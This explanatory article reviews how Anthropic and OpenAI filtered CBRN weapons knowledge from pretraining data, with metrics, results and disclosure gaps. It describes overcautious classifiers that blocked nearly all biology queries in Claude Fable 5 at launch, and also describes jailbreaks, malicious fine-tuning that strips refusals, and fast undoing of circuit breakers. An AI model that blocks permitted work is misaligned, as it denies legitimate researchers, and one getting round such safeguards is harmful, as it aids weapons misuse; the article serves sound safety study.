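# Filtering weapons knowledge out of AI pretraining data: what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

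## Why would a developer remove weapons knowledge from training data?

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected documents or words from text before a language model learns from it. Researchers had earlier altered training text to make models less toxic and less likely to leak private information. In August 2025, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) described filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The reasoning is that a model cannot recall a fact it never learned. It is less clear whether a developer can remove such facts without also losing much ordinary chemistry and biology, and whether removing them makes a model less dangerous.

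### What training leaves in the weights

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The developer assembles a very large collection of documents, much of it from the internet, and trains the model to predict each next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes), to make the correct continuations slightly more probable. Weights that encode some virology help the model predict the text of virology papers, so a model trained on enough of these papers learns some virology.

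In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. They may then add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that flag harmful text. In the design Anthropic (2026) describes on its policy page, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete.

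Neither safeguard removes the knowledge from the model's weights. A classifier is separate from the model, and refusal training apparently doesn't change the weights very deeply. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) typically adds a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, working at OpenAI, fine-tuned one of the company's models by rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks, such as the science test GPQA, held up.

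### The case for filtering

A developer that relies on refusals and classifiers has to keep them working for as long as anyone can use the model. Users may find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around these safeguards. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it wrote that it expected new jailbreaks to appear. Someone who steals the model's weights can also run it without the classifiers, so the same announcement describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

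A developer may also release a model as open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes this freedom to modify as the defining challenge for the safety of open-weight models. It cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If so, an ability that first appears in a closed model behind a company's classifiers will probably soon appear in an open model without them.

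Safeguards can also fail by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A flag intended for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that similar, undiscovered gaps were more likely to exist than it had thought.

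Filtering appeals to developers because, in theory, one intervention before training covers failures that otherwise need separate defences. If the knowledge is missing from the weights, people can't extract it by jailbreaking, stealing or downloading the model, and a flag set by mistake won't restore it. Data controls can fail too. The Next Web also reports that one of Anthropic's mechanisms for excluding data from training failed repeatedly, and that some of the company's evaluations leaked into the training text.

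Removing dangerous knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, has a poor record. The Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives this as a reason to filter the training data instead, since users can often still elicit the supposedly unlearned knowledge, or the procedure damages useful abilities. Tagging harmful documents in the training data rather than deleting them does not solve the problem either, because the model still learns what is in them.

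Circuit breaking is one of the stronger methods for suppressing knowledge after training, but further training can undo it. The method trains the model on two sets of text, preserving the network's internal activity on the harmless set and scrambling it on the harmful one. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected this way on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly wore off, although nothing in the new text had been chosen to restore the biology knowledge. They also report that existing techniques for making open models resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer when someone is trying to recover the knowledge, a step being one update of the weights. At the speed of their own attacks, which ran on two graphics processors against a fairly small model, several hundred steps would take roughly an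 hour.

### Dual-use knowledge

Much of what a filter might remove is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate science and weapons work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A paper on growing a virus is therefore useful to a vaccine maker and possibly to someone who wants to cause harm, and the filter must either keep it or drop it. The filter arguably has less information than a classifier that monitors conversations, because the paper doesn't show who will later ask about it or why. Chen and colleagues accept that it is an open question how far a developer can target only the harmful information.

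Caution can obstruct legitimate work, as Anthropic's experience with deployed classifiers illustrates. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which reduced the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Even after that, Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

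A company can correct an overcautious classifier in weeks, as this one did, and can relax it for researchers whose identity it has checked. Overcautious filtering is harder to correct because the missing biology is unavailable to every user, trusted or not, and restoring it requires more training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial workaround for models that stay on a company's servers. The company would still filter dual-use knowledge out of the training data, but would give the model access to a database of that knowledge when it is working for trusted users.

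### How researchers measure success

A filter has to be tested for whether it removed dangerous knowledge and kept useful knowledge. A public test of real weapons expertise would itself be dangerous, so researchers mostly use a substitute called WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover material that is related to weapons of mass destruction but safe to publish. The biology questions cover dual-use virology, bioterrorism, the genetic engineering of viruses and similar topics. One asks which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher needs to know.

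The usual test of whether a model has kept useful knowledge is MMLU, another public multiple-choice set, which covers 57 subjects including law, history, philosophy and the sciences. A lower score suggests that the filter removed too much. Chen and colleagues look separately at chemistry and biology, because the questions closest to the filtered material are the most informative. Even in these subjects, the boundary between useful and hazardous knowledge is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of their measure of benign biology because those questions overlap heavily with WMDP.

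Both tests offer four options per question, so a model that guesses at random will score about 25%, and only the part of a score above that is evidence of knowledge. If filtering lowers a model's score from 45% to 35%, the raw score drops by ten points, but the model loses half of its advantage over guessing. When the starting score is already close to 25%, a very small change can look large as a percentage of that advantage, so both figures are useful.

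O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so 25% is not a reliable floor. A model can do rather well without knowing any biology. They trained their own models only until accuracy on these questions reached 50%, just four points above the longest-answer rule. They also built two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. Results on these versions deserve more trust than results on the original.

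Every version of WMDP tests knowledge of facts, not the ability to build a weapon, which also takes laboratory skill, planning and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Wallace and colleagues used tests closer to these skills, covering tacit laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in experimental protocols. They found that models that answered long written questions very well still fell far short of human experts at debugging protocols. A low WMDP score after filtering is therefore evidence that the knowledge is gone, but weaker evidence that the model is less dangerous, since the facts may not have been what a would-be attacker lacked.

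### The thresholds that made the question urgent

In the months before August 2025, both companies decided that they could no longer treat the danger as remote. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, links levels of capability to sets of safeguards. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is required for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain or make CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but the model's test results had improved so much that the company could not rule this out.

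Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment measures target extended, end-to-end help with a weapons project. Anthropic says they do not aim to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Most WMDP questions test single facts, so a filter judged by WMDP and a classifier built for ASL-3 address partly different problems.

OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift" (help beyond what they could have obtained without it) that allows them to create known biological threats. The first OpenAI product to receive this classification was ChatGPT Agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user (Fortune, 2025). The classification, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), was also a precaution, as OpenAI said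 it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both designations remain in use. OpenAI extended the High treatment to gpt-5-thinking, again as a precaution. Anthropic now uses its safety levels only to describe safeguards already in place, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts this among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. The underlying concern has also become less hypothetical. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that, by its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that the company had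 blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and disclosed that it had filtered their pretraining data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, published a few days later by O'Brien and colleagues, noted that several frontier developers had by then mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, what method they used, or how they judged the result. On 19 August, Anthropic published a study comparing models trained with and without the filtered material.

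## What did Anthropic's filtering experiment do, and what did it find?

To measure the effect of filtering, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of language models from scratch. In each pair, they trained one model on ordinary pretraining data and the other on data they had filtered to remove CBRN weapons material.

Anthropic's researchers used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold. A model trained on less text is usually worse at everything, so they drew the filtered data from a larger initial pool to give both models the same number of training examples. Any difference between the two models' test scores should then reflect which documents they were trained on rather than how many.

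### Finding the harmful documents

The main method was the constitutional classifier, which Anthropic already used to guard its chatbots. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company builds one. Staff first write a "constitution" that sorts uses of a model into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that may be permissible but relate to the threat. Anthropic then generates artificial prompts and answers of each kind and trains a language model to tell them apart.

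Chen and colleagues applied the idea to documents in two ways. They fine-tuned a small model on labelled examples, and gave the rules as a prompt to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no extra training. They compared these classifiers with three other methods.

Holdout loss, the most complex of the three, relies on models predicting familiar kinds of text better than unfamiliar ones. The researchers run each document through an ordinary model and a "canary" model specialised in CBRN material. They make the canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. If the canary predicts the text much better than the ordinary model, the document probably resembles the harmful material.

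FastText is a far simpler classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The simplest method takes a list of worrying names and measures how densely they occur in a document.

| Method | What does the scoring | Relative cost | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules | High | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | Moderate | 0.94 |
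| Holdout loss | An ordinary model and a canary, both based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High | Lower |
| FastText | Word and word-pair statistics | Orders of magnitude below the small model | Lower |
| Named-entity matching | A list of names | Lowest | None reported |

The F1 score combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

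F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. If half the documents in a test set are harmful, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F1 score for the list of names because they intended the list to catch only some kinds of harm.

Anthropic's researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless set, and a version of it without safety training answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful set. Separating these two sets of answers is probably easier than sorting the mixture of papers, forum posts and partly relevant web pages in a real training corpus, because one model wrote both sets.

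Harmful documents are also rarer in the real corpus than in the test set, which can make a filter less precise than its F1 score suggests. As an invented example, suppose that half of a test set is harmful, and that a classifier catches 94% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.94. If it then scans 100,000 web pages of which only 100 are harmful, it will flag 94 of those along with about 6,000 harmless pages, so fewer than 2% of the pages it flags are harmful. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but a score of 0.94 on artificial documents doesn't establish that most of what the filter removed was dangerous.

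Chen and colleagues read samples of the real documents that the filter had flagged and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove. They couldn't tell from this check how many harmful documents the filter missed.

### Choosing a filter

The prompted classifier had the best F1 score, but running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They then tried to improve on it by adding either the list of names as a parallel check or the prompted classifier as a second step. They trained models on the filtered data and compared each filter's reduction in WMDP score with the loss of chemistry and biology ability.

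The list of names did not consistently help, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents that contained them. Adding the prompted classifier made the filtering less effective, and models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising" and suggest two reasons. Real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones on which the prompted classifier did so well. Harm may also be hard to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples.

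Neither suggestion fully accounts for an increase. A second step that wrongly cleared harmful documents would weaken the filter, but a weak filter should leave the WMDP score about where it was. The rise may be noise, in which case scores in this experiment can move that far by chance. The replacement documents may also have contained some relevant science. Either way, the F1 ranking was a poor guide to which filter would work, and the only reliable test was to train a model on the filtered data. Anthropic settled on the fine-tuned classifier alone.

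### The 33% reduction

For multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues report how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing the filtered model kept:

score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model did no better than chance. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%:

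(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about a third of the advantage, which is the 33% reported in the study's summary. The drop in raw accuracy was 2.9 percentage points.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, an accuracy of 33.7% corresponds to knowing about 12 answers in every 100, and 30.8% to knowing about 8. By this estimate, filtering removed about 4 known answers per 100 questions. The estimate is rough because real models also have partial knowledge and can rule out bad options.

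Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. These margins matter more for the reduction than for the raw scores, because the reduction is one small number divided by another. If both accuracies were off by the full 0.4 points in the least favourable directions, the scores would be 33.3% and 31.2%, and the reduction would be 25%. In the most favourable case, it would be 41%. If the two errors are independent, combining them with the usual formula gives a reduction of 33%, plus or minus about 5.5 points.

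Chen and colleagues don't say whether ±0.4 is a standard error or a wider confidence interval. If it is a standard error, the size of the reduction is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 22% to 44%. Even then, the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its own standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Anthropic tried several thresholds and apparently chose which one to use for the headline figure after seeing the results. This adds further uncertainty, because picking an attractive result from several noisy ones tends to exaggerate the effect a little. Training a fresh pair of models at the same threshold would have been a good check.

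### What the filter cost

Prose and computer code have no multiple-choice answers, so for these Chen and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lower is better. To make the results point the same way as the others, they flipped the ratio:

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raised perplexity by 5%, the ratio would be 1.05 and the score 0.95. As on WMDP, a score of 1 means no change, but the two scales are not otherwise comparable. A score of 0.67 on WMDP reflects a drop of 2.9 points in accuracy, while the same score on prose would mean that perplexity had risen by a third and the model was badly damaged.

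The choice of threshold trades safety against usefulness. A high threshold removes only the documents the classifier scores as most harmful. Lowering it removes more weapons material, but also more documents that merely resemble it. When the filter became too aggressive, performance fell mainly on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

At a threshold of 0.939, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of their tests of useful ability, which covered chemistry and biology, MMLU as a whole, prose, code and mathematics. Across the range of thresholds, filtering did not seem to hurt scores on the tests other than mathematics. Mathematics scores varied more, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. There is no obvious reason why removing weapons text should improve a model's mathematics, so these swings are probably mostly noise.

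The chemistry and biology result matters most for the dual-use problem, and it is encouraging. A blunt filter would have lowered both the WMDP score and the MMLU science score, but this one detectably lowered only the WMDP score. The science test is noisy, though, so a small loss could have gone undetected. MMLU also probably contains little of the specialised virology or toxicology that a working scientist would miss first. The evidence therefore fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that filtering works "without severely compromising usefulness" better than their statement elsewhere that it works "without compromising usefulness".

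### How much the experiment can support

The largest limitation is that the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. It scored 33.7% on WMDP, below the 46% that picking the longest answer scores on the biology part. The experiment shows that filtering can remove a third of a small amount of knowledge, but not what it would do to a model that answers most of the questions correctly and might be able to work out missing facts from the ones it has.

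Chen and colleagues describe the size of their models only as "medium", which matters because the effect of filtering seems to depend on scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments that removed medical knowledge from training text by filtering tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 7,000, measured in training compute. If the same is true of weapons knowledge, a larger model might lose more than 33%. Both the method and the subject were different, so these results don't predict what would happen with weapons knowledge, but they are a reason to run the weapons experiment at several model sizes.

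Anthropic also did not disclose what share of the data the filter removed. A 33% reduction could come from discarding one document in a thousand or one in twenty. Discarding one in twenty would risk removing far more ordinary science and require much more replacement text.

Chen and colleagues also used WMDP at almost every stage of the work. Its questions seeded the harmful documents they used to rank the classifiers, and WMDP scores then guided the choice of filter and provided the main result. This design favours filters that are good at spotting the kind of material WMDP covers, though it doesn't mean that they trained the filter on the answers. Dangerous knowledge outside WMDP's scope could remain in the data without affecting any number in the study. The filter may also have removed hazardous details that WMDP deliberately leaves out, which the results wouldn't show. A second test of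 hazardous knowledge, held back until the end, would have helped with both problems.

When Anthropic decides how to release a model, it uses tests that resemble the real danger much more closely. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources averaged 25% on the graders' scale. Those who could also use Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much, although every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and it adopted the ASL-3 precautions partly because the result was close to that limit. Nobody has published a similar trial comparing a filtered Claude model with an unfiltered one, so there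 is no way to tell how a 33% reduction on WMDP would change such a result.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or by supplying it in a prompt. They point to O'Brien and colleagues, who attacked their own filtered models with fine-tuning. They also want to try methods that don't rely on a classifier, because a classifier judges what a document is about, which is not quite the same as what a model learns from it. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer, might identify the documents that raise a model's WMDP score, including some that look innocent.

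### Has Anthropic filtered its released models?

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment. They write of removing information from "our models' pretraining data", but they don't say that any publicly available Claude model was trained on the filtered version. Five days before their post appeared, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had complained about this kind of silence in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), saying that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly afford to filter, "and who knows if they do it".

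Anthropic's descriptions of its training data do not settle the matter. In the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it had used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication (removing repeated text) and classification. It used nearly the same words in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and in its Transparency Hub summaries of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). "Classification" could include searching for weapons material, but it could just as well mean sorting web pages by quality. None of these passages mentions CBRN.

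European Union rules require a more detailed account, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 is only slightly more informative. Anthropic reports that it filters, scores and blocks illegal content, but most of what a CBRN filter would target, such as published virology, is legal. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in a box for describing any other processing of the data. Because the box is optional, the answer is weak evidence that no CBRN filter exists.

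The lists of safeguards against weapons misuse are better evidence, since a company that relied on data filtering would have good reason to mention it there. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it matched its measures to each requirement of the standard. Under "defense in depth", which calls for several layers of protection, it listed classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and threat intelligence, but not data filtering. Seventeen days after the filtering study came out, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) again described the company's protections as classifiers and monitoring.

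In the chemical and biological weapons section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes seven measures for its more capable models, and pretraining filters are not among them. The only data filter mentioned there applies to text that customers supply when they fine-tune a model. But Anthropic also blacked out an eighth item "for public safety considerations", along with one of the changes it had made since 2025. Either redaction could concern training data or something else. The Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026, again lists classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, threat intelligence, rapid responses and security for the weights.

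Based on these sources, Anthropic may have filtered CBRN material out of some released models, but it has not publicly presented such filtering as a protection it relies on. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, later wrote that filtering had not seemed the right fit. OpenAI was more open about the filtering behind its gpt-oss models.

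## What did OpenAI filter from gpt-oss, and did it make a difference?

The main account of the gpt-oss filter is one sentence in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. A later passage adds only that the company removed "certain harmful data" of this kind.

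Wallace and colleagues, whose paper accompanied the release, report that OpenAI also downsampled several biology datasets, using about half as much text from them. Unlike the filter, which targeted hazardous documents, this reduced biology text more generally, presumably including a lot of harmless material.

OpenAI had used these filters a year earlier, for GPT-4o. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it said it used its Moderation API (a service that sorts text by type of harm) and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards". The system card lists CBRN last, after child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. OpenAI did not describe the CBRN filtering separately or say how accurate it was.

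OpenAI did not expect much of these filters, which it called an additional layer of defence. It wrote that most effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", a limit that comes from the dual-use problem.

That reasoning fits gpt-oss less well than GPT-4o. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers behind other safeguards, but anyone who downloads gpt-oss can remove those safeguards. A filter that OpenAI designed as an extra layer for a closed model may therefore be the hardest protection to remove from the open one, provided it filtered out the right documents.

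### The comparison with o4-mini

Anthropic measured its filter's effect by training pairs of models that differed only in their data, but OpenAI has not published results for an unfiltered gpt-oss. The closest comparison is a short one by Wallace and colleagues between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

gpt-oss and o4-mini score about the same on general benchmarks such as GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, as they had trained gpt-oss, so that neither model would lose marks by declining to answer. They did not find the expected gap, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as one would predict from its general ability.

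This result is a test of downsampling, although Wallace and colleagues discuss it under the heading of filtering. Downsampling is the only difference in the data that they name, and they don't say that o4-mini lacked the CBRN filter. It probably had one. OpenAI was already filtering for CBRN content in 2024, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* from February 2025 describes using the same combination of Moderation API and safety classifiers on training data, two months before o4-mini came out. If both models' data went through the filter, its effect would be the same in both and the comparison could not detect it.

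Halving a type of text is also a much weaker intervention than removing it. Suppose 40 documents in the training data explain a certain laboratory technique. Downsampling by half leaves about 20, which is probably enough for a large model to learn the technique, while a filter that catches all 40 leaves none. The reduction may also have been smaller than half. Wallace and colleagues write in one place that gpt-oss had half as much biology data, but in another that OpenAI downsampled "several" datasets. If OpenAI downsampled only those, it would have kept all the biology text in the rest of the corpus, such as ordinary web pages.

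Another reason for caution is that the biology tests may not be very sensitive to missing facts. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions that the models answered without web access, OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model got 16.8% right and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI attributes the gap to gpt-oss being smaller. So gpt-oss seems to have retained fewer facts overall, yet it keeps up with o4-mini in biology, perhaps because the biology tests reward reasoning more than recall. OpenAI also let both models browse the web in at least one biology test, so gpt-oss may have looked up facts it hadn't learned.

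Wallace and colleagues conclude from the result that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" for safety. This seems right for downsampling, because OpenAI removed about half the text in several datasets without visibly reducing biology ability. It may still be wrong for the CBRN filter.

They also conclude, more tentatively, that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology text. This is plausible for text like that in the downsampled datasets. If losing half of it barely reduced the model's ability in biology, restoring it should help little. But the argument doesn't extend to documents that the CBRN filter removed, because gpt-oss may never have seen anything like them. And if attackers would gain nothing by restoring the data, the filtering was ineffective.

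### How capable could an attacker make gpt-oss?

The o4-mini comparison is a small part of a study that Wallace and colleagues did to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead wanted to know what a determined attacker could turn the model into, so they acted as the attacker. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

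OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible on biology, with access to a web browser. It calls this malicious fine-tuning. It compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below its "High" level for biological risk, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other biology tests. It generally scored higher than the three open models, though often by little. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on finding mistakes in published protocols, and within the margin of error of all three on long written questions about biological threats. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, a new test based on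 unpublished protocols.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so an attacker could get more out of those models than their scores suggest. When they tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, which is closer to how they had tested the other models, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

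OpenAI also compared the models with human experts:

| Test | Human score | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile of PhD experts); 80% (experts' most common answers) | All between the two |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert) | All below |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile of PhD experts) | All below |

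OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. They also warned that a series of such small increases could bring open models to High without any single release looking like a large change.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. Its four automated benchmarks cover work with human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and advanced biology. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and was roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI says that SecureBio, overall, placed gpt-oss above DeepSeek but below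 o3 in reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so the claim that they had caught up with gpt-oss is based on OpenAI's own tests.

These results are relevant to whether OpenAI should have released gpt-oss, but they provide little evidence about whether the filter worked, because every version of gpt-oss in the study had the same filtered pretraining. The model could have been slightly weaker than o3 whether the filter worked well or did nothing.

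The attack also left out the most direct test of the CBRN filter, which would have been to pretrain the model further on the documents the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues write in their limitations that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge of the world rather than on reasoning. More pretraining might therefore have made the model more capable than their method did. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and is better suited to drawing out what it already knows than to teaching it many new facts. OpenAI was unusually well placed to run this test, since it had built the filter and could presumably recover the documents. Without that experiment, "worst case" is too strong a term for the one kind of attack that filtering is meant to prevent.

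### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked for reviews of its fine-tuning method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models. OpenAI says it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test and added a protocol test whose answers the models could not have seen online.

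METR made 17 of the recommendations and writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, though METR's table adds up to eight. The difference matters little, because METR thinks OpenAI carried out five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as urgent and addressed part of the sixth.

The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below human experts on certain tests, but not how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to classify it as High.

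The verdict may have depended heavily on one test, ProtocolQA. METR points out that it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal the other tests did not. OpenAI later added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also falls short of the experts, so the verdict now depends somewhat less on ProtocolQA.

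OpenAI would consider only METR recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the fine-tuning or the tests, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

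The threat model did not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. This exclusion is especially relevant to filtering because such retraining is one of the more likely ways for an open model to regain missing biology knowledge, even if the start-up has no malicious intent. None of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned the pretraining filter.

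Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that the filter did very little, because gpt-oss did not seem noticeably worse at any biology task. Greenblatt was most disappointed by the virology troubleshooting scores, having hoped that a developer would filter virology text heavily enough to lower them a lot. But Greenblatt still gave a 40% chance that the filter had a big effect.

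The virology scores are good evidence that gpt-oss kept a lot of practical virology. They are weaker evidence about weapons-specific material, because a narrow filter could have removed that and left ordinary virology for vaccine makers and other legitimate users. The models could also browse the web during OpenAI's virology test, although OpenAI blocked some sites to prevent cheating. Still, if what an attacker lacks is the skill to rescue a failed virology experiment, a filter that leaves that skill in the model fails to remove something important, even if it removes many weapons documents.

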